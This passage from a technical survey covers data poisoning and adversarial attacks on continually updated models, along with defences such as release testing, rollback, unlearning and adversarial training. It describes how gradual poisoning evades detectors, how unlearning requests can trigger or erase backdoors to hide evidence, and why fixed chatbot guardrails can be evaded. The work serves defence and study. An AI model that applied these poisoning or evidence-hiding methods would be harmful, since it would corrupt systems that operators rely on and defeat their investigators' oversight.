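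The defence failed against a more focused attack, in which the attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in one future email, such as a competitor's bid. The older messages did not resemble that email, so testing on them did not reveal the harm. Nelson ran larger tests for his 2010 thesis, with about 1,000 training messages and an attacker who supplied 1%:

| Attack | Messages measured | Correct without the defence | Correct with the defence |
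|---|---|---|---|
| None | All legitimate mail | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary of common words | All legitimate mail | 47% | 95% |
| Focused, half the words guessed | Targeted messages | 6% | 19% |
| Focused, all the words guessed | Targeted messages | 0% | 21% |

The defence wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages. Nelson warns that it may also slow learning, because a new kind of spam can resemble legitimate mail more than it resembles old spam, so the defence can mistake it for harmful data.

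The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Nelson used three samples per message, so checking 1,000 messages takes at least 3,000 extra training runs. That is feasible for a filter that counts words, but not for a large neural network. Testing messages one at a time can also miss an attack, like the one by Pang and colleagues, whose data do harm only in combination.

### Testing the new model before release

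It is cheaper to train on the whole batch and then test the resulting model on held-out data, which the learner never trains on. The difficulty is telling a small loss of accuracy from chance. For a model with accuracy p on n test examples, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% accuracy on 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so a drop of that size looks like noise. As with refusal rates, such losses can add up if the operator compares each model only with its predecessor, and 20 of them would lower accuracy to 84%. If the operator instead compares every model with the original and allows a drop of two standard errors, or 0.6 points, the alarm should sound at about the third update.

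Running both models on the same examples makes the test more sensitive. Suppose they disagree on 200 of the 10,000 examples, and one of them is right each time. If the models were equally accurate, their scores would typically differ by about √200, or 14 examples, by chance. A drop of 0.3 percentage points is 30 examples, so the operator has some evidence of a real decline after a single update. But an attacker can respond by causing a smaller drop with each update, so the operator still needs to compare against a fixed reference.

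A fixed reference becomes misleading when the world changes. The invented figures below show how a spam filter from January might compare with two later updates, after spammers have changed their methods:

| Model | Accuracy on January's test | Accuracy on new, verified examples |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 90% | 80% |
| Honest update | 87% | 89% |
| Poisoned update | 89% | 82% |

The poisoned update scores higher than the clean one on January's test. On the new examples the clean update scores higher, but both beat January's model, so a rule that only required an improvement on that model would accept the poisoned update. The operator therefore needs fresh test data from a source the attacker cannot influence, and preferably a recent model trained only on trusted data for comparison. A system that releases a version every five hours and tests each on 10,000 new examples would need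 about 17.5 million verified labels a year, and the average accuracy could still hide a targeted attack.

### Gradual poisoning

Filters that learn from the data they accept can also drift one small step at a time. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this in a detector that watches traffic on a backbone network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic. It splits each new measurement into a part that fits these patterns and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large. Every week it retrains on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it flagged.

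The attacker wants to flood a victim along one route through the network, so they first send varying amounts of extra traffic along that route. The detector learns this variation as normal, and little of the later flood then falls outside the normal pattern it has learned.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. The attacker had to increase average traffic on the affected links by about 18% to raise this rate to 50% in a single week. A gradual attack reached the same rate in three weeks by increasing traffic only 5% a week. The detector discarded only about 5% of the extra traffic in the slower attacks, because each week looked much like the one before. Hu and Duan's comparison of consecutive updates would also have difficulty detecting such gradual changes.

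Rubinstein and colleagues' more robust detector, Antidote, looks for patterns with the largest median absolute deviation instead of the largest variance. For values r, this measure is

1.486 × median of |r − median of r|

A few extreme values hardly change it, as in the batch-normalisation example. Antidote also uses medians to set its alarm threshold, so a few extreme values hardly change the threshold either.

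An attacker who added a given amount of extra traffic in one week succeeded about half as often against Antidote as against the original detector. In Nelson's thesis, after ten weeks of a gradual attack with 2% weekly growth, the original detector missed more than half of floods, while Antidote missed fewer than 20%. Faster attacks became less effective after a few weeks because Antidote rejected more and more of the extra traffic. The slowest attacks kept becoming more effective, though, so Antidote mainly delays attackers.

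These tests may overstate how well Antidote would work in practice. The attacks targeted the original detector, and Nelson leaves open what the worst attack on Antidote would be. The gradual attacks also ran on simulated traffic with no long-term change, whereas the real traffic had changed so much over six months that the original detector often did badly even without an attack.

A filter built once from clean data cannot drift in this way, but it becomes outdated. A filter that keeps learning gets some protection from Kloft and Laskov's rule, which switches off learning when false alarms rise.

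### Waiting before learning

An operator can hold new data back for a while to give users time to report problems and investigators time to find hostile accounts. Suppose an attacker supplies 5% of the network monitor's traffic, and each day investigators find and remove half of the remaining hostile data. After two days, the attacker's share has fallen to about 1.3%. If requests are capped at 20 kilobytes and honest requests average 10, the most the attacker can shift the estimate in the long run falls from 0.5 kilobytes to 0.13.

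But the monitor now learns two days late. If honest requests grow by 0.5 kilobytes a day, the delay adds a lag of 1 kilobyte, which is a larger error than the attack could have caused without the delay. In this example, waiting reduces the combined error from the lag and the attack only if honest traffic changes by less than about 0.19 kilobytes a day. If nobody investigates the data while it waits, the delay only allows time for a warning from elsewhere.

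### Restoring and replaying

When an attack has changed the model, the quickest remedy is to restore a checkpoint from before the attack. This takes little computation, but it also discards what the model has learned since that checkpoint, as periodic resets do in test-time adaptation.

Storage need not be a major obstacle. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a version every five hours for a month takes about 2 terabytes. Working out when the attack began is harder. The first changes in a gradual attack may be indistinguishable from noise, so the operator may restore a version that is already poisoned. The operator also has to restore anything else the poisoned data changed, such as filter thresholds, replay buffers and written notes.

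To recover the lost learning, the operator can then replay the logged data without the hostile points. This requires a record of every update, including the order of the data and the settings. It also takes time, during which new data keep arriving. If the backlog is L days long and the system can train s times as fast as data arrive, catching up takes

L/(s − 1)

days. For a ten-day backlog, this is 1.1 days at ten times normal speed and ten days at twice normal speed.

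Replay may not reproduce the model that would have existed without the attack, because the logged data can depend on the poisoned model. For example, Cursor's users react to the answers they receive. If those answers came from a poisoned model, the log doesn't show how users would have reacted to a clean one. Similarly, an intrusion detector that deletes the traffic it rejects cannot replay legitimate requests that a poisoned version rejected.

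### Removing the influence of chosen examples

If an operator knows which examples were hostile, removing only their influence would preserve the rest of what the model has learned. This is simple for a running average, where a value followed by k more updates has a weight of η(1 − η)^k in the current estimate. With η = 0.1, a 1,000-kilobyte request that arrived ten updates ago has a weight of about 0.035. Replacing it with a typical 10-kilobyte request lowers the estimate by about 34.5 kilobytes, without replaying any updates.

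In a neural network, each gradient depends on the current weights, so a hostile example also changes the effect of every later example. Machine unlearning refers to methods for removing chosen data from such models. *Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, which removes the data's influence completely, from approximate unlearning, which reduces it below a threshold.

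One exact method, SISA, uses a voting ensemble like those certified against false labels. To remove an example, the operator retrains only the model whose part of the data contained it. This works well for a single person's record, but poison may be spread across many parts. If 50 hostile examples fall at random into 20 parts, about 18 parts will contain at least one, so the operator has to retrain nearly every model. The operator also needs a record of which part each example went into.

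Approximate methods avoid most of this retraining but are less reliable. *MUBox* (2025) tested several on an image classifier trained with falsely labelled photographs, assuming that the operator had already identified all the false labels. One method, PGU, could remove 2,500 such photographs, but the classifier lost accuracy when the number rose to 5,000. Success also varied greatly with the type of poisoning. Similarly, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), cited in *Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, found that existing methods often failed to remove the effects of poison even when given a list of only the poisoned examples.

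In practice, the list may be incomplete. *Data Duplication* (2025) describes an attacker who adds altered copies of existing training data that affect the model in the same way but look different enough to escape a search for duplicates. If the operator removes only one version, the model is likely to keep what it learned from both. An attacker could also submit many variants of poisoned data in the hope that investigators miss some.

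Attackers can also exploit the removal process. Privacy laws let people ask for their data to be deleted, so outsiders can trigger this kind of update too. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), the attacker spreads a weak malicious signal across several categories of training data, then gets the operator to remove some clean examples, which activates a hidden backdoor. Checking the examples in the removal request would reveal nothing wrong. The attack's success rate was more than 32% higher than that of earlier attacks of the same kind.

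*Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) describes an attack that uses unlearning to hide the evidence. The attacker designs a backdoor that unlearning can remove, uses it, and then has it erased. Tests of the current model may find no trace of the backdoor, so investigators would need the earlier checkpoints as evidence. An operator should therefore test a model after a removal as carefully as after any other update, and keep the version from before it.

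## Updating as a defence: keeping resistance to adversarial inputs

Freezing a model protects it from poisoning but leaves it exposed to every evasion attackers find after its release. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained an image classifier to withstand attacks that slightly change pixel values. It classified 69.7% of images correctly under such an attack, but only 2.1% under one that warps the image by moving pixels a short distance. If someone had invented the warping attack after the model's release, the developer would have had to update the model or add a separate filter.

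### NIST's proof

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof in support of continuous monitoring and updating. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, concerns the guardrails that stop a chatbot from answering forbidden prompts. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, represents all the guardrails together as a checker C. Given a statement T and a proposed proof p, the checker returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The main theorem states that every checker has some true statement T about the forbidden prompts for which

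C(T, p) ≠ 1 for all p

The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to one produces another, but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. T is therefore true for some forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify T for one of them, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it. The program's length is fixed except for the number n, and writing down even n = 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits. For large n, the program would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts T.

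Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any fixed set of guardrails. The proof does not fully establish this, because a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the forbidden ones, although it would make the chatbot useless. To rule out useful guardrails, a theorem would also have to limit how many acceptable prompts the guardrails may block.

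The practical case for updating relies more on experience. Vassilev cites tests in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, and points out that ordinary language is ambiguous. For example, a request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Nobody can test every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens.

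The theorem covers a fixed set of guardrails, and it applies again after each update. Vassilev suggests that updating the rules to include newly discovered attacks may still be effective, because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. NIST recommends that red teams constantly search for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails against them, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new exploits too expensive for attackers to find. In a separate NIST report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) say that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI systems are still at an early stage.

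Nothing in the proof describes a system that learns from untrusted data. In the updates that Vassilev recommends, the defenders decide what to add.

### Adversarial training and why it fades

Guardrails surround a model, whereas adversarial training tries to build resistance into its weights. For each training example, the developer searches for the small change δ that increases the loss most, then trains the model on the altered input with its correct label. The model learns to minimise the average over all examples of

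max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)

where y is the correct label and ε is the largest change allowed.

Suppose a classifier adds up weighted features and labels an input positive if the total is above zero. In a typical positive example, one strong feature has a value of 1 and 1,000 weak features have a value of 0.05 each. An attacker can change every feature by 0.1. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.05 to the score but lets the attacker subtract 0.1, so adversarial training pushes these weights towards zero. Ordinary training pushes them back up, because weak features help with unaltered inputs. If the strong feature has a weight of 1 and later updates raise each weak weight from 0 to 0.02, the scores change as follows:

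| | Unaltered input | Worst altered input |
|---|---|---|
| After adversarial training | 1 | 0.9 |
| After ordinary updates | 2 | −0.1 |

The attack now succeeds, even though the score on the unaltered input has doubled. A test on ordinary data would show only the improvement.

*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues that training a deep network on a new task acts like an adversarial attack on its old knowledge, because the updates tend to line up with the few directions in which the loss on earlier tasks rises steeply.

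### Keeping resistance across tasks

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, described their work as the first on resistance to adversarial inputs in continual learning. A year later, Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, proposed a way to preserve this resistance without storing old data. It builds on gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that would affect earlier tasks. In the existing version, a change ΔW to a layer's weights has to satisfy

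X ΔW = 0

where the rows of X are the inputs that the layer received on earlier tasks. The layer's outputs for those inputs then stay the same, but its sensitivity to small changes may not. Suppose a model outputs x1, and x2 was zero in all earlier inputs. Raising the weight on x2 from 0 to 5 changes none of the earlier outputs, but an attacker who alters x2 by 0.1 can now move the output by 0.5.

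Ru and colleagues therefore add a second condition,

S ΔW = 0

where S describes how the layer's inputs change when the original image changes slightly. If both conditions hold in every layer, the network keeps its outputs on earlier images and reacts to small changes in the same way as before. In practice, the method protects only the most important directions, because protecting all of them could leave the network unable to learn. In the first layer, the second condition would forbid any change at all, so each task gets its own first layer. The system then has to know which task an image belongs to.

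They tested the method on four sequences of ten tasks, two of which appear in the table below. One used handwritten digits, with pixels shuffled differently for each task, and the other divided CIFAR-100 into groups of ten categories. During training, a penalty made the loss less sensitive to small changes in the image, which has a similar effect to adversarial training. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over all ten tasks at the end of training. The attacked images come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

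| Update method | Digits, unaltered | Digits, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 36.8 | 14.1 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| EWC | 84.9 | 39.4 | 30.5 | 12.6 |
| GEM, which uses stored examples | 96.4 | 12.1 | 47.7 | 21.2 |
| Projection, first condition only | 97.2 | 70.4 | 53.7 | 34.4 |
| Projection, both conditions | 97.6 | 81.6 | 48.0 | 36.6 |

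With ordinary gradient descent, the network's accuracy on attacked digits from earlier tasks fell by an average of 75 percentage points between learning each task and finishing the sequence. With both conditions, it fell by only 1 point. An operator could easily miss such a loss. GEM, for example, was still 96.4% accurate on unaltered digits and 75.5% accurate under a weaker attack, but only 12.1% accurate under AutoAttack.

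On CIFAR-100, the second condition raised accuracy on attacked images by 2.2 points but lowered it on unaltered ones by 5.7. Ru and colleagues suspect that the extra restrictions limit the network's ability to learn. They also used weaker attacks than usual, with changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness range on CIFAR-100, because at typical strengths every method lost much of its resistance after two or three new tasks. Improving resistance may not have to reduce ordinary accuracy, since *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that its method usually improved resistance while keeping ordinary performance competitive or better.

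### Learning to resist new attacks

Dai and colleagues keep the task the same and introduce new attacks one at a time. The defender has a grace period after each new attack, and then the model must keep its loss under all known attacks below a strict limit. The quickest response is to fine-tune on the new attack alone, but this weakens resistance to older ones.

To reduce this effect, the researchers penalise the distance between the network's scores for an image and for an altered version of it. They prove that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is at most proportional to the sum of the distances by which each attack can move the scores, apart from a small sampling error. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, before and after an update against the warping attack:

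| Training | Unaltered images | Pixel-value attack | Warping attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 91.2 → 80.9 | 69.7 → 45.5 | 2.1 → 54.5 |
| With the penalty | 89.4 → 87.2 | 69.8 → 62.2 | 48.2 → 61.5 |

The penalty gave the model considerable resistance to warping before it was exposed to any warped images. It also lengthened the update from 2.8 hours to 4.2.

The gains faded again when two more attacks arrived and the model trained only on the latest attack each time. Accuracy under the warping attack ended at 3.9% without the penalty and 25.8% with it. Using the penalty and also mixing earlier attacks into each update kept it at 58.5%. Training the original model and updating it this way took 26.9 hours in total, and the final version classified 34.9% of images correctly under all four attacks. Training a new model on the most damaging of the four attacks for each image reached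 37.4% but took 61.1 hours. On two other datasets, training from scratch gave better results than updating.

### Defences that adapt at the moment of prediction

Another group of defences responds to each input as it arrives, either by altering it to remove a suspected perturbation or by adjusting the model. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine of them with full knowledge of how they worked. All nine were weaker than their developers had reported. The table shows five examples, with accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images in per cent and computing time relative to the same network without the defence:

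| Defence | Reported | Retested | Network without defence | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the image with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Cleans the image using a self-supervised task | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Uses a collection of other images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adds noise and optimises the input | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Adds a layer based on differential equations | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |

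Four of the nine defences, including the last three in the table, made an already resistant network slightly worse. The original tests were often flawed because the attacks did not suit the defence. For the differential-equation layer, the developers prepared attack images using the undefended network and then tried them on the defended one. Their attack program returned the original image whenever it failed to fool the undefended network, so most of the supposedly attacked images were unaltered.

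Stronger tests since then have been equally discouraging. Many recent defences add noise to an image and then use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise together with any perturbation. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found that inaccurate gradients had made these defences look stronger than they were. Earlier tests had also tried each image only once, but the noise is random, so an attacker can resubmit a failed image and get a different result. An image that fools the system 30% of the time has a 97% chance of fooling it at least once in ten independent attempts. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard defences of this kind had 0.0% accuracy against an attack from *DiffBreak*, while its own newer method remained substantially more accurate.

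Thorough tests of this kind take a lot of computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimated the worst-case accuracy of one diffusion defence at 14.1%, but its attack could process only 16 images a day on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, two processors running for two days can test about 64 images, so the estimate could easily be off by several points.

The vision-language model CLIP has similar defences. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) compares CLIP's internal representation of an image with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences point in a similar direction, it treats the image as adversarial and moves the original representation away from those of the copies. ATAC averaged 76.7% accuracy on six datasets under a standard attack, but only 7.2% when the attacker took the defence into account. In the same study, accuracy fell from 16.5% to 1.3% for an earlier defence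 from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), which was designed for attackers who did not know about it.

One warning sign in ATAC's results was that, across 13 datasets, it was more accurate on attacked images (80.9%) than on unaltered ones (60.2%), although an attack should make images harder to classify. Su and Balogh explain that the standard attack pushes an image directly away from its correct label, a direction ATAC can detect and reverse. When the attack instead aimed for a chosen wrong label, ATAC's accuracy averaged 35.4% on six datasets. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* describes attackers who know about the defence as an open challenge for methods that use random transformations, such as SAFER.

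### Adversarial training on a poisoned stream

Adversarial training is mainly a defence against evasion. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested whether a version of it could protect online learners from poisoning, using five learners based on decision trees and network traffic from internet-connected devices. One attack changed labels, and the other added random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. For the defence, they also trained the learners on a copy of each batch that they had attacked in the same way.

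The table gives accuracy under the label attack, in per cent, for three of the learners:

| Learner | Defence | No poisoning | 40% poisoned | 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Random Patches | No | 93.6 | 28.6 | 5.5 |
| | Yes | 11.2 | 15.3 | 90.6 |
| Leveraging Bagging | No | 89.8 | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| | Yes | 42.9 | 29.6 | 54.3 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | No | 94.2 | 83.9 | 5.8 |
| | Yes | 12.3 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

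Nwokoye and colleagues highlight that the defence restored accuracy to 90.6% when the attacker poisoned everything. But the same defence reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 11.2% when there was no attack. The scores suggest that there were two categories. If so, the defence probably reversed labels itself, which would correct those the attacker had already reversed but make correct labels false. Normal adversarial training avoids this problem because it alters the input and keeps the correct label.

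Results for the noise attack were better. With 40% of the data poisoned, the defence raised the accuracy of Leveraging Bagging from 60.7% to 90.4%. But a model that always predicted the most common category would have scored about 94.2%, the same as several of the learners. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here of whether the learners could recognise the rarer category.

The study did not measure computing time, but the defence doubles the number of training examples. The researchers also tested whether concept-drift alarms could locate the poison. None of the alarms coincided with a falsely labelled example, and in one test with noise, only one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned example. The researchers plan to repeat the runs and test for statistical significance.

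### Verified attack examples and raw traffic

The traffic defenders use to detect a new attack also contains the attacker's data. Suppose spammers send 1,000 messages a day in a new disguise, and a filter accepts 800 of them. If the filter trains every night on its own decisions, it learns from 800 of these messages labelled as normal mail and 200 labelled as spam, so the disguise works better the next day.

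User reports can reverse this. If users report 560 of the accepted messages, 760 labels are correct and 240 are wrong. But the spammers can send another 600 disguised messages to accounts they control and mark them as normal mail. The wrong labels then outnumber the correct ones 840 to 760.

Updates from verified examples give attackers much less control. An analyst can confirm a few of the messages, work out how they are disguised and apply the same disguise to thousands of messages from a trusted collection. The labels are already known, and the spammers cannot affect how many examples the filter trains on. Dai and colleagues create their training examples this way from labelled images. The updates Vassilev recommends also depend on attacks that defenders have identified, so the NIST proof does not support learning directly from raw traffic.

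However, if verification takes two days, 1,600 disguised messages reach users before it finishes. It also protects only against attacks that somebody has noticed. *Learning to Verify* (2026) points out that adversarial training may protect less well when the real attack differs from the one used in training.

Correct labels do not prevent all harm either. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, correctly labelled spam made the filter block legitimate mail. An attacker could similarly send a chatbot many forbidden requests containing ordinary phrases, hoping the next update will block those phrases everywhere. The operator therefore has to test each update on ordinary inputs and older attacks, as well as the new attack, before releasing it.

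An operator can keep raw traffic out of the training data and still use it to discover new attacks. A temporary rule can block a new disguise until a verified update is ready. If the rule also blocks legitimate mail, the operator can delete the rule, which is much easier than removing the influence of poisoned data from a model's weights.
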